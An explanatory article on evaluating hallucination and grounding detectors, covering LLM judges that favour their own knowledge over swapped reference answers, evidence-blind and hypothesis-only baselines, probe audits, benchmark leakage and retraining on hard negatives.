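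Although the supported summary scored at least as high in all but 3.1% of cases, correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct decisions. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0.95 for supported and true, 0.65 for supported and false, 0.45 for unsupported and true, and 0.15 for unsupported and false. Here *S* is 0.5 and *T* is 0.3. This judge ranks the supported claim higher in every pair, but with a cut-off of 0.7 it would reject every supported claim that is false.

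Another possible explanation doesn't involve the judge's knowledge. If the editing left traces of the original fact in an altered article, the article would still partly support the true summary, and the gap should be smaller. Checking the altered articles for such traces, or using documents as short as the Facebook example, would rule this out.

### Newer judges and swapped answers

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on a similar conflict, using a reference answer as the evidence instead of a document. Each model had to decide whether a candidate answer agreed with the reference. The researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, then paired each reference with one candidate that matched it and one that didn't. This gives the same four combinations of support and truth.

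The researchers made two kinds of replacement. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as changing Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A plausible swap uses a wrong but sensible answer written by GPT-5, such as changing what Iceland is made of from volcanoes to glaciers. They kept only replacements that all the judges considered wrong.

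The table shows the results on SciQ, a set of science questions that produced some of the largest failures. An ideal judge would accept all the supported, false answers and none of the unsupported, true ones. The acceptance rates for the unsupported answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Random swap: supported, false | Random swap: unsupported, true | Plausible swap: supported, false | Plausible swap: unsupported, true |
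|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 32.1% | 18.8% | 76.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 18.3% | 8.8% | 83.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version (2025) | 92.7% | 76.0% | 96.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (2025) | 14.7% | 16.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version (2025) | 94.4% | 25.4% | 97.2% | 5.8% |

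Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges rely too much on their own knowledge, but the table shows they do so in different ways. After a random swap, GPT-4o accepted about 14% of the answers whether or not they matched the reference. A judge that accepted all true answers would have accepted nearly all the true but unsupported ones. GPT-4o behaved more like a judge that requires both support and truth, or one that rejects almost everything when the reference looks absurd. As a hallucination detector, it would raise many false alarms.

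The thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, made the opposite mistake. It accepted most answers that were supported or true, including 76.0% of the true answers that the reference did not support. A detector that did this would miss hallucinations that happen to be true.

GPT-5 did much better, with its accuracy falling by no more than 2.8 percentage points across the four datasets when the reference was wrong. It was still more likely to accept an unsupported answer if the answer was true. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, it accepted 7.4% of unsupported answers that were true after a random swap and 2.9% of those that were false. The failure that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o showed is therefore not inevitable in an LLM judge, although GPT-5 had not eliminated it.

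Several controls support the explanation based on prior knowledge. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, accuracy hardly changed, so altering the reference was not enough to cause the problem. Replacing a person with someone famous lowered accuracy more than replacing them with someone obscure. The judges also followed a wrong reference more often on facts that change quickly, where their prior knowledge was probably weaker. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family.

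The random swaps exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because a person whose answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy might also suspect a mistake. The plausible swaps are closer to the subtle errors in a good set of hard negatives, and most judges handled them much better. Short reference answers also remove much of the difficulty of grounding, such as finding the relevant sentence in a long document. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to summaries or fact-checking. Because the swaps replace whole answers, they also don't test whether a judge can detect a reversed relation or an added detail.

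### What instructions and reasoning change

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to rely only on the evidence. Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, along with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when a wrong reference replaces the correct one.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible |
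|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 40.3 | 8.1 |

Explicitly telling the judge not to use its own knowledge helped with random swaps, although a large drop remained, and made little difference with plausible swaps. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a judge ignores its own knowledge just because the prompt tells it to.

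Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps on all four datasets but made results worse with random swaps on three. The drop of 66.2 points on SciQ means GPT-4o got at most 33.8% of the swapped cases right. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%, so reasoning must have led it both to accept many true answers that the reference did not support and to reject false answers that the reference did support. The researchers read 50 explanations from random swaps in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had used outside knowledge. For the question about Mowgli, it noted that the answer matched the reference, then rejected the answer because the reference was wrong.

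The thinking versions of Qwen3 accepted far more answers that were supported but false than the ordinary versions, so reasoning doesn't always have the effect it had on GPT-4o. However, the two versions were trained separately, and their training may matter more than the length of their reasoning. A cleaner test would run one model at several levels of reasoning effort on the same claims and report the two conflicting cells separately, because an average would hide a change from false alarms to misses.

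*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports the same kind of mistake when GPT-4o graded longer answers. In one example, the context recommended polishing a decayed tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil to relieve toothache. A model repeated this advice, as its instructions required, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.90 between the human graders.

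Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make the problem worse. They found that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was about 31 percentage points less accurate at answering from a passage when the passage was implausible and contradicted the model's prior knowledge. But that test had GPT-5.2 answer questions, not judge other answers. The results for GPT-5 as a judge are more direct evidence, and they suggest the opposite. Answering and judging may also place different demands on a model, since a judge is given the candidate answer and only has to compare it with the passage.

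### Judging scientific answers without evidence

ReFACT, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of corrupted scientific answers, uses two edits that are common in tests of grounding. Of its 1,001 answers from a Reddit science forum, 527 contain a negated fact and 474 a replaced term, such as "your RNA" for "your DNA". The judges received only the question and the answer, with no evidence to compare against, so ReFACT measures scientific knowledge rather than grounding.

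The judge's tasks in the benchmark are to decide whether a single answer contains an error, pick the corrupted answer from a pair, locate the error, and restore a replaced term after the error has been marked. A location counts as correct if the text it shares with the true location is at least half of all the text the two cover together.

| Task (accuracy) | GPT-4o | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
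|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one answer | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| Compare two answers | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| Locate a negation | 66% | 61% | 69% |
| Locate a replaced term | 47% | 46% | 13% |
| Restore the term | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tasks, so even the best of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, judged single answers only moderately well. A model could also reach a correct verdict without identifying the error, and a test that records only the verdict would give it full credit. Among the wrong locations that models gave for replaced terms, about 61% were unrelated to the error, and many were prominent scientific words elsewhere in the answer.

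The low scores for restoring a term are partly due to strict marking. The judge had to produce the original wording, so "DNA" would not match "your DNA". Wang and colleagues chose this rule because similarity scores were high for plausible corrections that reversed the facts, a weakness embedding detectors share.

Surprisingly, all three models did worse when they could compare the original and corrupted answers side by side. The smaller Gemma-3-12B did better with the comparison, 71% against 65%, so this is not a general rule. A judge that compares answers may favour one position, and an evaluator can check for this by showing each pair in both orders.

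Reasoning didn't help on ReFACT either. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.707 with a plain prompt, 0.704 with worked examples and 0.640 with examples and step-by-step reasoning. This is understandable if the model doesn't know the relevant science, but it is little evidence about reasoning in a grounding test, where the model is given the facts. Supplying the original answer as evidence would turn ReFACT into such a test.

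### A plain judge against other detectors

The tests so far each isolate one weakness. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared a plain judge with other detectors on errors that arose naturally. They built Trivia+, which contains 3,224 answers from three language models, with documents averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. Human annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any sentence contradicted the document or went beyond it. About 35% of the answers met this definition.

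The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), was prompted to think step by step before deciding whether the document supported every part of the answer. It was compared with Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on labelled examples from each benchmark, and with SelfCheckGPT, which generates several more answers and checks whether they agree with the original. The table gives F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | SelfCheckGPT with Claude |
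|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.825 | 0.996 | 0.869 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.617 | 0.671 | 0.346 |
| Trivia+ | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.675 |

On Trivia+, the plain judge had the highest F1 without any training on the task. It led even though the comparison slightly favoured the other two detectors, whose thresholds Chen and colleagues chose to maximise F1 on the test set itself. But the judge had the lowest AUROC, at 0.766, compared with 0.777 for Mistral-7B and 0.795 for SelfCheckGPT, partly because it gave only two verdicts while the others gave graded scores. Overall, the three seem to have performed about equally well.

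None of them performed very well. Flagging every answer in Trivia+ would give an F1 of about 0.52. The judge caught 82.1% of the hallucinated answers, but only 60.1% of its flags were correct. It wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful answers, a figure calculated from the published scores. Adding three examples of earlier mistakes to its prompt, or rewriting the prompt with an automatic tool, didn't improve its F1.

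Mistral-7B scored almost perfectly on HaluEval after training on it, but similar training on RAGTruth and Trivia+ gave F1 scores below 0.7. This is a reason to be cautious about tests made of machine-written errors, because a trained detector may learn how a particular benchmark's hallucinations were written. The judge had less opportunity to do so because it had no such training.

Trivia+ doesn't test overlap attacks directly. Chen and colleagues looked for hallucinations among questions where one model's answer shared few words with the human reference answer. They acknowledge that this may miss subtle errors that keep most of the correct wording, although AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between groups with different amounts of overlap. Their overlap measure also compares answers with the reference answer, not with the document.

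Long documents were harder for every detector. The judge's F1 was 0.712 for documents under 1,000 characters, 0.722 for those from 1,000 to 5,000 and 0.621 for longer ones. From the shortest documents to the longest, Mistral-7B fell from 0.725 to 0.504 and SelfCheckGPT from 0.739 to 0.508. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in each group, which could account for some of the decline, but not for the judge's advantage over the others on the same long documents. Even after training, a single human annotator was right only about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the long documents, so they combined several votes for each label.

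## Checking whether the detector reads the evidence at all

A language model that learned in training that Facebook bought Instagram can classify a claim about the purchase without using the document. A trained checker can also ignore the document if the ungrounded claims in its test have a recognisable style. In both cases, the result will look like a measure of grounding. The simplest check is to remove the evidence and run the test again, which gives an evidence-blind baseline. Grounding is a relation between the claim and the evidence, so a detector given only the claim should score no better than chance. Any higher score comes from other information, such as facts learned in training or the style of the claims.

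### The hypothesis-only test

The method comes from research on entailment. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses (the claims) in ten datasets without showing it the premises (the evidence). On six of the ten, it did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. The table shows accuracies in per cent for four of the datasets.

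| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published model with the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

For SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. People asked to write false sentences tend to use the same few methods. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which reports a similar experiment, gives an example in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradiction contains the word "not", and the neutral sentence adds that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. Inserted negations and invented motives are also common ways of making hard negatives, so a designer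 who uses them only in ungrounded claims will recreate the problem.

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a single word predicts a label:

p(label | word) = (hypotheses with that word and that label) ÷ (hypotheses with that word)

If "not" occurs in 50 claims and 45 of them are ungrounded, a detector can judge 90% of those claims correctly from that word alone. A test designer can calculate this percentage for every word before running any detector.

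A blind score at chance is harder to interpret. The DPR hypotheses replace a pronoun with the right or the wrong noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". The blind classifier did no better than guessing, but neither did the best published model that saw the premise, so the result doesn't show that any model used the evidence. A newer language model might also reject the sentence about thieves without seeing the premise, because it has learned more about dogs than a small network from 2018 had. The blind baseline should therefore be at least as capable as the detector, and ideally the same model.

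Some recent comparisons leave this baseline out. *HalluScan* (2026) compares its detectors with random scores, flagging every response, and always choosing the most common label. None of these uses the text of the claim, so they can't show whether a detector could predict the label from the claim's wording alone.

### How much of the score survives

To compare a blind detector with a full one, the evaluator first subtracts what guessing would score:

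surviving share = (blind score − guessing) ÷ (full score − guessing)

For SNLI, the share is (69.0 − 34.3) ÷ (89.3 − 34.3), or 63%. Dividing 69.0 by 89.3 gives 77%, which is too high because it counts lucky guesses as signal. For AUROC, the value for guessing is 0.5. For F1, a sensible reference point is the score from flagging every claim, which is 0.667 when half the claims are ungrounded.

Chundru and Biswas (2026) ran such a test in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, using a checker they had trained on HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers. They removed the source passage from the test examples without retraining the checker. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to their F1 scores.

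| Task | With the source | Without the source | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 | 97% |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 | 22% |

Chundru and Biswas conclude that the checker reasons about entailment and doesn't exploit surface patterns. The results on summaries support this, but the results on questions do not. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the wrong answers to questions often contain implausible names or numbers, which the checker can detect without the passage. When they applied the same checker to scientific claims, its AUROC was 0.515, and it called nearly all of them hallucinated. A checker that had learned to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers would be expected to do this, although the change of subject could also explain it.

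The drop for summaries may overstate how much the checker uses the source. The checker was trained only on examples with sources, so the unfamiliar input could have caused some of the drop. Training a second checker from scratch without sources would test the dataset rather than this particular checker, because it would show how much of the task a detector can learn from the answers alone.

An LLM judge needs a different prompt for the blind run, since it makes no sense to ask whether a missing document supports a claim. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has a suitable one. Its judge is given only the question and the answer, and is prompted to look for suspiciously specific details, conflicts with well-known facts, false confidence and internal inconsistency. The paper uses this judge as a detector, but comparing its results with those of the same model given the document would show how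 well a judge can do with only general knowledge and suspicion.

### Changing the document instead of the claim

A high surviving share doesn't prove that a detector ignores the evidence. A detector that only checks claims against the document and never makes a mistake has an AUROC of 1.0. If the ungrounded claims are clumsy enough for a blind detector to reach 0.9, the surviving share is 80%, even though the first detector didn't use the clumsiness. The share shows that the test can't distinguish between a detector that uses the evidence and one that uses the clumsiness. To find out which one a detector uses, the evaluator can keep the claim and swap the document.

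The wording of claims in FEVER, a dataset generated from Wikipedia, reveals a lot about their labels. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, could tell supported from refuted claims with 79.1% accuracy without the evidence and 92.2% with it. If the two labels were equally common, the model kept 69% of its above-chance accuracy when the evidence was removed. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster and colleagues (2019) expanded FEVER test pairs into symmetric sets, in which the same claim appears with evidence that supports it and with evidence that refutes it, so a detector that judges by the claim alone will be right exactly half the time.

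*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that BERT's accuracy was 85.6% on the ordinary FEVER examples and 55.1% on the symmetric ones. Harder sentences in the symmetric pairs could explain some of this drop. But 55.1% is so close to chance that BERT can't have made much use of the evidence in these examples.

Scores for two claims and two documents show how an ordinary test can hide the problem. These are from an invented detector.

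| Claim | Document: Acme acquired Birch | Document: Birch acquired Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Acme acquired Birch | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Birch acquired Acme | 0.30 | 0.40 |

With the first document, the detector correctly scores "Acme acquired Birch" 0.60 higher than the other claim. With the second document, it still scores "Acme acquired Birch" 0.40 higher, which is wrong. A test with only the first document would miss this error. Swapping the documents changes each claim's score by only 0.10. The other 0.50 of the original gap comes from the detector's tendency to score "Acme acquired Birch" higher regardless of the document.

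The replacement document should cover the same subject, or the detector can respond to the change of topic. Swapping in an unrelated document is still an easy first check. It leaves every claim ungrounded, so a detector that still ranks the originally grounded claims higher must be getting its information from the claims themselves.

If a detector fails the swap, it may have missed the relevant sentence or misjudged it. Xia (2026) separates similar failures in question-answering models by giving them no evidence, then only the supporting evidence, then the full context. A detector has trouble finding evidence if it passes with only the relevant sentence but fails with the whole document, and trouble using evidence if it fails with both.

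The difference between the two runs can itself serve as a detector. *Residual Stream Contrast* does this with Whisper, a speech recognition system that can produce a fluent transcript without any audio. The method feeds Whisper the same transcript with the real audio and with null audio, and measures how much Whisper's hidden states change. If they barely change, the transcript probably didn't depend on the recording. The method's AUROC was 0.948 on a strict subset of 325 examples. A text version would compare a claim's score with and without its document. A contradicting document would also change the score, so the detector would need to consider the direction of the change as well as its size.

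### The answer-only audit

Internal-state probes need this kind of check because they can pick up almost any property of a text that a language model represents internally. In their audit *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Magata and Shimomura tested probes on hard negatives. They used teacher forcing, feeding the model a finished answer instead of letting it write its own, and recorded its activations.

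The audit used two kinds of probe, one based on logit-lens trajectories and the other on hidden-state dynamics, or how the activations themselves change. Lee and Yoshinaga's *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* explains that the logit lens converts the hidden state at each layer into scores for the words the model might produce next. Their version follows six groups of words, such as "true" and "false", through the layers, which gives 192 numbers for a model with 32 layers.

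Magata and Shimomura ran the probes with the answer alone, with the question and the answer, and with the question, the retrieved context and the answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the context and the correct answer, and had it write several types of hard negatives. On this set, the probes worked nearly as well with the answer alone as with the full input.

The result was less extreme on PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents. With the full input, a hidden-state probe had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.97. Random guessing would score the share of positive examples in the test. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above that baseline. If half the examples were positive, the answer-only AUPRC would be 0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47, or about 0.88. Magata and Shimomura call this a mixed case because adding the context improved the score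 slightly.

Two controls check for faults in the experiment. The first randomly shuffles the labels before training. This leaves no real relationship to learn, so the probe should perform at chance on new examples. If it doesn't, the procedure has a mistake, such as testing on examples from the training set, whose random labels a large probe can memorise. The second control replaces each answer with its hash, a meaningless string computed from the answer. If the probe still succeeds, it must be using something other than the words, such as the order of the examples in a file.

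Both controls indicated that the probes were responding to the natural wording of the answers and not to a simple mistake of this kind. They don't show whether the probes relied on style, length, the model's knowledge of the facts or something else about the wording. Lee and Yoshinaga's probe, using Llama-3.1-8B, classified standalone true and false statements with 90.7% accuracy without a document to consult. The model's own true-or-false answers were 90.0% accurate, so its knowledge may explain most of that result. Shuffling the words within each answer would be a useful third control for the audit, since it keeps the vocabulary and length but destroys most of the meaning.

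A detector given only the answer separated true from false much less well on TruthfulQA, where people wrote both kinds of answer, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently. This suggests that Gemini left traces in its hard negatives. The comparison is imperfect because TruthfulQA answers are short, concern common misconceptions and come without retrieved documents.

### Traces of the writer

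Generated hard negatives often differ from grounded claims in who wrote them as well as in whether the evidence supports them. If a language model writes all the ungrounded claims and the grounded ones come from an existing dataset, a detector can succeed by recognising the model's style, without reading the evidence.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such traces in entailment hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers given only the hypotheses were highly accurate, including a simple one that just counted words. Classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model also worked much better on those from other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so different models seem to leave some of the same traces.

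Evaluators often test a detector on a second benchmark to rule out shortcuts. If different language models wrote the false claims in the two benchmarks, a good score on the second is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models may leave similar traces in the claims they write.

The best remedy is to have the same writer produce both kinds of claim. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues added back-translated sentences to PAWS so that its reordered sentences would include both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. A designer who asks a model to write an ungrounded claim can also ask it to rewrite a grounded one, with the same instructions about length and tone. An evidence-blind baseline will then show whether the wording still reveals the label. Swapping the document while keeping the claim avoids the problem altogether, since the same sentence appears with both labels.

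### Two answers in one prompt

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), the largest study of these problems, compares 22 detection methods on six collections of answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested all 22 with Llama-3.3-70B and a few with 11 other models. Most of the methods use hidden states or the model's confidence. They conclude that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of the field's reported progress.

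Their best-known result comes from TxtEmb, a text-only control that calculates the cosine between TF-IDF vectors (word counts weighted towards rare words) of the reference answer and the hallucinated answer. They report an AUROC of 0.98 for TxtEmb on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that any internal-state method with a similar score may only be picking up differences in wording.

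The published formula doesn't define a usable detector, though, because it gives one number for each pair of answers. If both answers receive that number, the grounded and hallucinated answers have the same set of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the program instead compares each answer with the reference, only the grounded answer matches perfectly, because it is the reference. The AUROC would then be close to 1 on any benchmark, even a well-made one. The reported figures match neither case, so the calculation must have involved a step that the formula leaves out. A deployed detector also has no reference answer to compare with. A classifier trained on the words of individual answers would be a sounder control.

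The paper attributes the flaw to the benchmarks. According to its diagram, the prompt for four of the six collections contains both answers, one marked as correct and the other as a hallucination. But this part of the leak comes from the prompts, because HaluEval stores the two answers in separate fields and the researcher decides what to show the model. *CHORD* (2026), for example, gives the model only the passage and the question, and keeps the hallucinated answer for evaluation.

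Detectors can also gain the same advantage in less obvious ways. The main experiments in *When the Wrong Key Wins* score each generated answer against a known alternative from the benchmark. In a control experiment that used only the generated answer, average AUROCs were 0.856 for Mistral and 0.781 for Qwen, so the method still works without the alternative. These figures are also the relevant ones for ordinary use, where no alternative is available.

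HaluEval also has a flaw of its own, so removing the second answer doesn't fully repair it. Chundru and Biswas gave their checker one answer at a time, without the passage, and it still had an F1 of 0.96 on questions.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also re-ran their own probe, DRIFT, on HaluEval questions with answers the model wrote freely. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is good evidence that the first score was inflated, but the new experiment both removed the answers from the prompt and replaced ChatGPT's false answers with the model's own. Testing the probe on one ChatGPT answer at a time would separate the effects of these two changes.

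Some of the other checks in *PARALLAX* are weaker than they appear. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels after training and took the average AUROC of about 0.50 as reassurance. But any fixed set of scores will average 0.5 over many such shuffles, even if the training procedure was faulty. DRIFT's AUROC on the medical questions also differs between tables, from 0.55 in the main table to 0.89 in the table meant to verify the high scores.

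### Why scores on RAGTruth disagree

*PARALLAX* gives particular weight to RAGTruth. It states in the text that all 22 methods had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, but its main table lists a probe based on the variance of activations at 0.78 and a method called PRISM at 0.39. If the 0.78 is correct, the paper's central claim about RAGTruth is wrong.

The sample was also small. Hussain and Kantarcioglu held out a fifth of their 500 answers for testing, with about 31 in the smaller class and 69 in the larger. In 95% of such tests, a detector that guesses would score between roughly 0.38 and 0.62. Scores from 0.43 to 0.57 are therefore consistent with guessing, but they don't rule out a modest ability to detect hallucinations. The score of 0.78 is far above the range for guessing.

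Text-based detectors such as LettuceDetect and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B that Chen and colleagues tested did much better than chance on RAGTruth. These results are consistent with *PARALLAX*, whose 22 methods did not include an entailment model or trained checker that compares the answer with the document. The closest method was prompting the model to assess whether an answer is true, which had an AUROC of 0.55. Hussain and Kantarcioglu themselves describe RAGTruth as unsolved for detectors based on activations.

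*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how much access to evidence can affect detection on a single set of questions about scientists. Three internal-state detectors had AUROCs of 0.569 to 0.657, and detectors based on the model's uncertainty had 0.528 to 0.580. MiniCheck, given the scientists' full profiles, reached 0.809, and a contrastive check against the profiles reached 0.987. The paper warns that this is not a fair comparison, since only the last two methods had the profiles.

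Another difference is that the labelled answers in RAGTruth were written by six older models, not by Llama-3.3-70B. The internal-state methods in *PARALLAX* therefore measured the activations of a model reading an answer it hadn't written. This needn't prevent detection, since the probe in *Grounding Probes* works the same way. But a method designed to detect a model's uncertainty as it writes an answer may fail when the model is only reading one.

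Earlier papers report AUROCs above 0.7 on RAGTruth for internal-state methods too, which is harder to reconcile. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers a convincing explanation. RAGTruth combines questions, summaries and a data-to-text task, in which the model describes structured data. About 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers to the data-to-text task contained hallucinations, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A program that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712.

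The table compares this program with three detectors that use the model's internal states, on answers from Llama-2-7B. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states. ReDeEP compares how much the model draws on the document with how much it draws on its own knowledge. The linear probe is a logistic regression on activations.

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
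|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text answers | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

All three detectors do better on the combined set than on any single task, because separating the tasks also raises their scores. Dubanowska and colleagues confirmed that the information needed to separate the tasks was available to the detectors. A linear probe on the model's activations could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly, probably because those prompts contain data in a distinctive format.

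*PARALLAX* describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering. If the sample left out the data-to-text task, the detectors could not have used this shortcut, which would explain why SAPLMA scored only 0.46 on it. The linear probe scored 0.638 to 0.690 within tasks, which suggests that activations carry a little information about hallucination. *LUMINA* (Yeh et al., 2026) reports consistently high AUROCs on RAG benchmarks for a newer detector that measures a model's use of context and of its own knowledge. Separate scores for each task, listed beside those of the task-only program, would help readers judge such results.

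Dubanowska and colleagues also tested the detectors on other datasets. After training on RAGTruth, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and SAPLMA had 0.552. ReDeEP needs no training but has settings to tune. Its AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, so it tended to rank answers in the wrong order.

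The probes may have failed because they learned clues specific to one dataset. But a new prompt format could also shift a model's activations enough to disrupt a linear probe that had learned something real. Swapping the evidence within one dataset avoids this problem because the format stays the same.

### Clues in the question

A detector can use the task shortcut in RAGTruth before the model has written anything, and individual questions can be just as informative. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied detectors that predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. They gave only the question to sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether the much larger Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access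 to Llama's activations, but its AUROC was still between 0.667 and 0.826 on six datasets.

Seo, Lee and Yeo describe several reasons why a question alone can help predict whether the answer will be labeled a hallucination. A model may be good at science and bad at history. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets accept only one of several correct answers and count the rest as hallucinations, which happens more often in certain subjects.

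Seo, Lee and Yeo then removed some of the clues. The effect was clearest on ParaRel, a set of factual questions. In the original version, a probe on Llama's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.888 and the question-only classifier had 0.826, a surviving share of 84%. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, the figures were 0.703 and 0.576, and the share was 37%. The probe's overall score was much lower, but more of it came from the model's internal state. They estimate that contribution by subtracting one AUROC from the other, which assumes that the two sources of information add up. This is only an approximation.

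*DRIFT* (2026) uses the same information, though its method differs from the probe in *PARALLAX*. A version given only the question outperforms earlier detectors in most settings, and the paper recommends it where speed matters. That version may be reasonable for deciding which questions deserve extra checking, but it can't determine whether a particular answer is grounded, because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

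The questions in these studies have no supporting documents, so the studies test a model's factual recall, not whether its answers are grounded in evidence. A grounding benchmark can have the same weakness if some kinds of question produce more ungrounded answers than others. Minimal pairs prevent this because each question has one grounded and one ungrounded answer. For naturally occurring errors, the evaluator can report a question-only baseline alongside the answer-only one.

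### Labels made from shared words

A detector can also do well without the evidence when the labels depend on the wording of the answer. Many studies label a generated answer as correct or incorrect using its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with human judgements and found that ROUGE had high recall but extremely low precision.

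Length is one way for such labels to go wrong. For single words, a common version of the score is

ROUGE = 2 × (matching words) ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the question is when Acme acquired Birch and the reference answer is "2019". The answer "Acme acquired Birch in 2019" scores 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The answer "Acme acquired Birch in 2019 after Birch lost its largest client" scores 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. Both are right, but with a cut-off at 0.3, the second would count as a hallucination, so a detector that flagged long answers would appear to work.

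Janiak and colleagues found that simple rules based on answer length could rival complex detectors. When they replaced the ROUGE labels with labels closer to human judgement, such as those from an LLM judge, the performance of several established detectors dropped by up to 45.9%. An LLM judge has its own biases, as the tests with swapped reference answers showed, so people still need to check a sample of its labels. For a grounding test, they should compare each claim with the document, because a reference answer may omit things the document supports.

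## What retraining on hard negatives reveals

A detector may accept a reversed claim such as "Birch acquired Acme" because its training data contained few reversals, or because its design can't represent who acquired whom. Adding reversals to the training data should fix the first problem, but the second would require a different detector.

### The inoculation test

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a test to tell these explanations apart. They take a trained model that does badly on a challenge set and train it further on a small number of examples from that set. They stop when its score on the original development data has not improved for five passes, then test it on new examples from both the original and challenge sets. The table shows three possible results for a hypothetical detector that starts at 90% on its original test set and 50% on a challenge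 set.

| Result | Original set afterwards | Attack set afterwards | Share of gap closed | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 89% | 86% | 90% | the training data lacked such cases |
| Little changes | 90% | 52% | 5% | the model can't learn the distinction |
| The original score falls | 74% | 88% | 95% | the two sets follow conflicting patterns |

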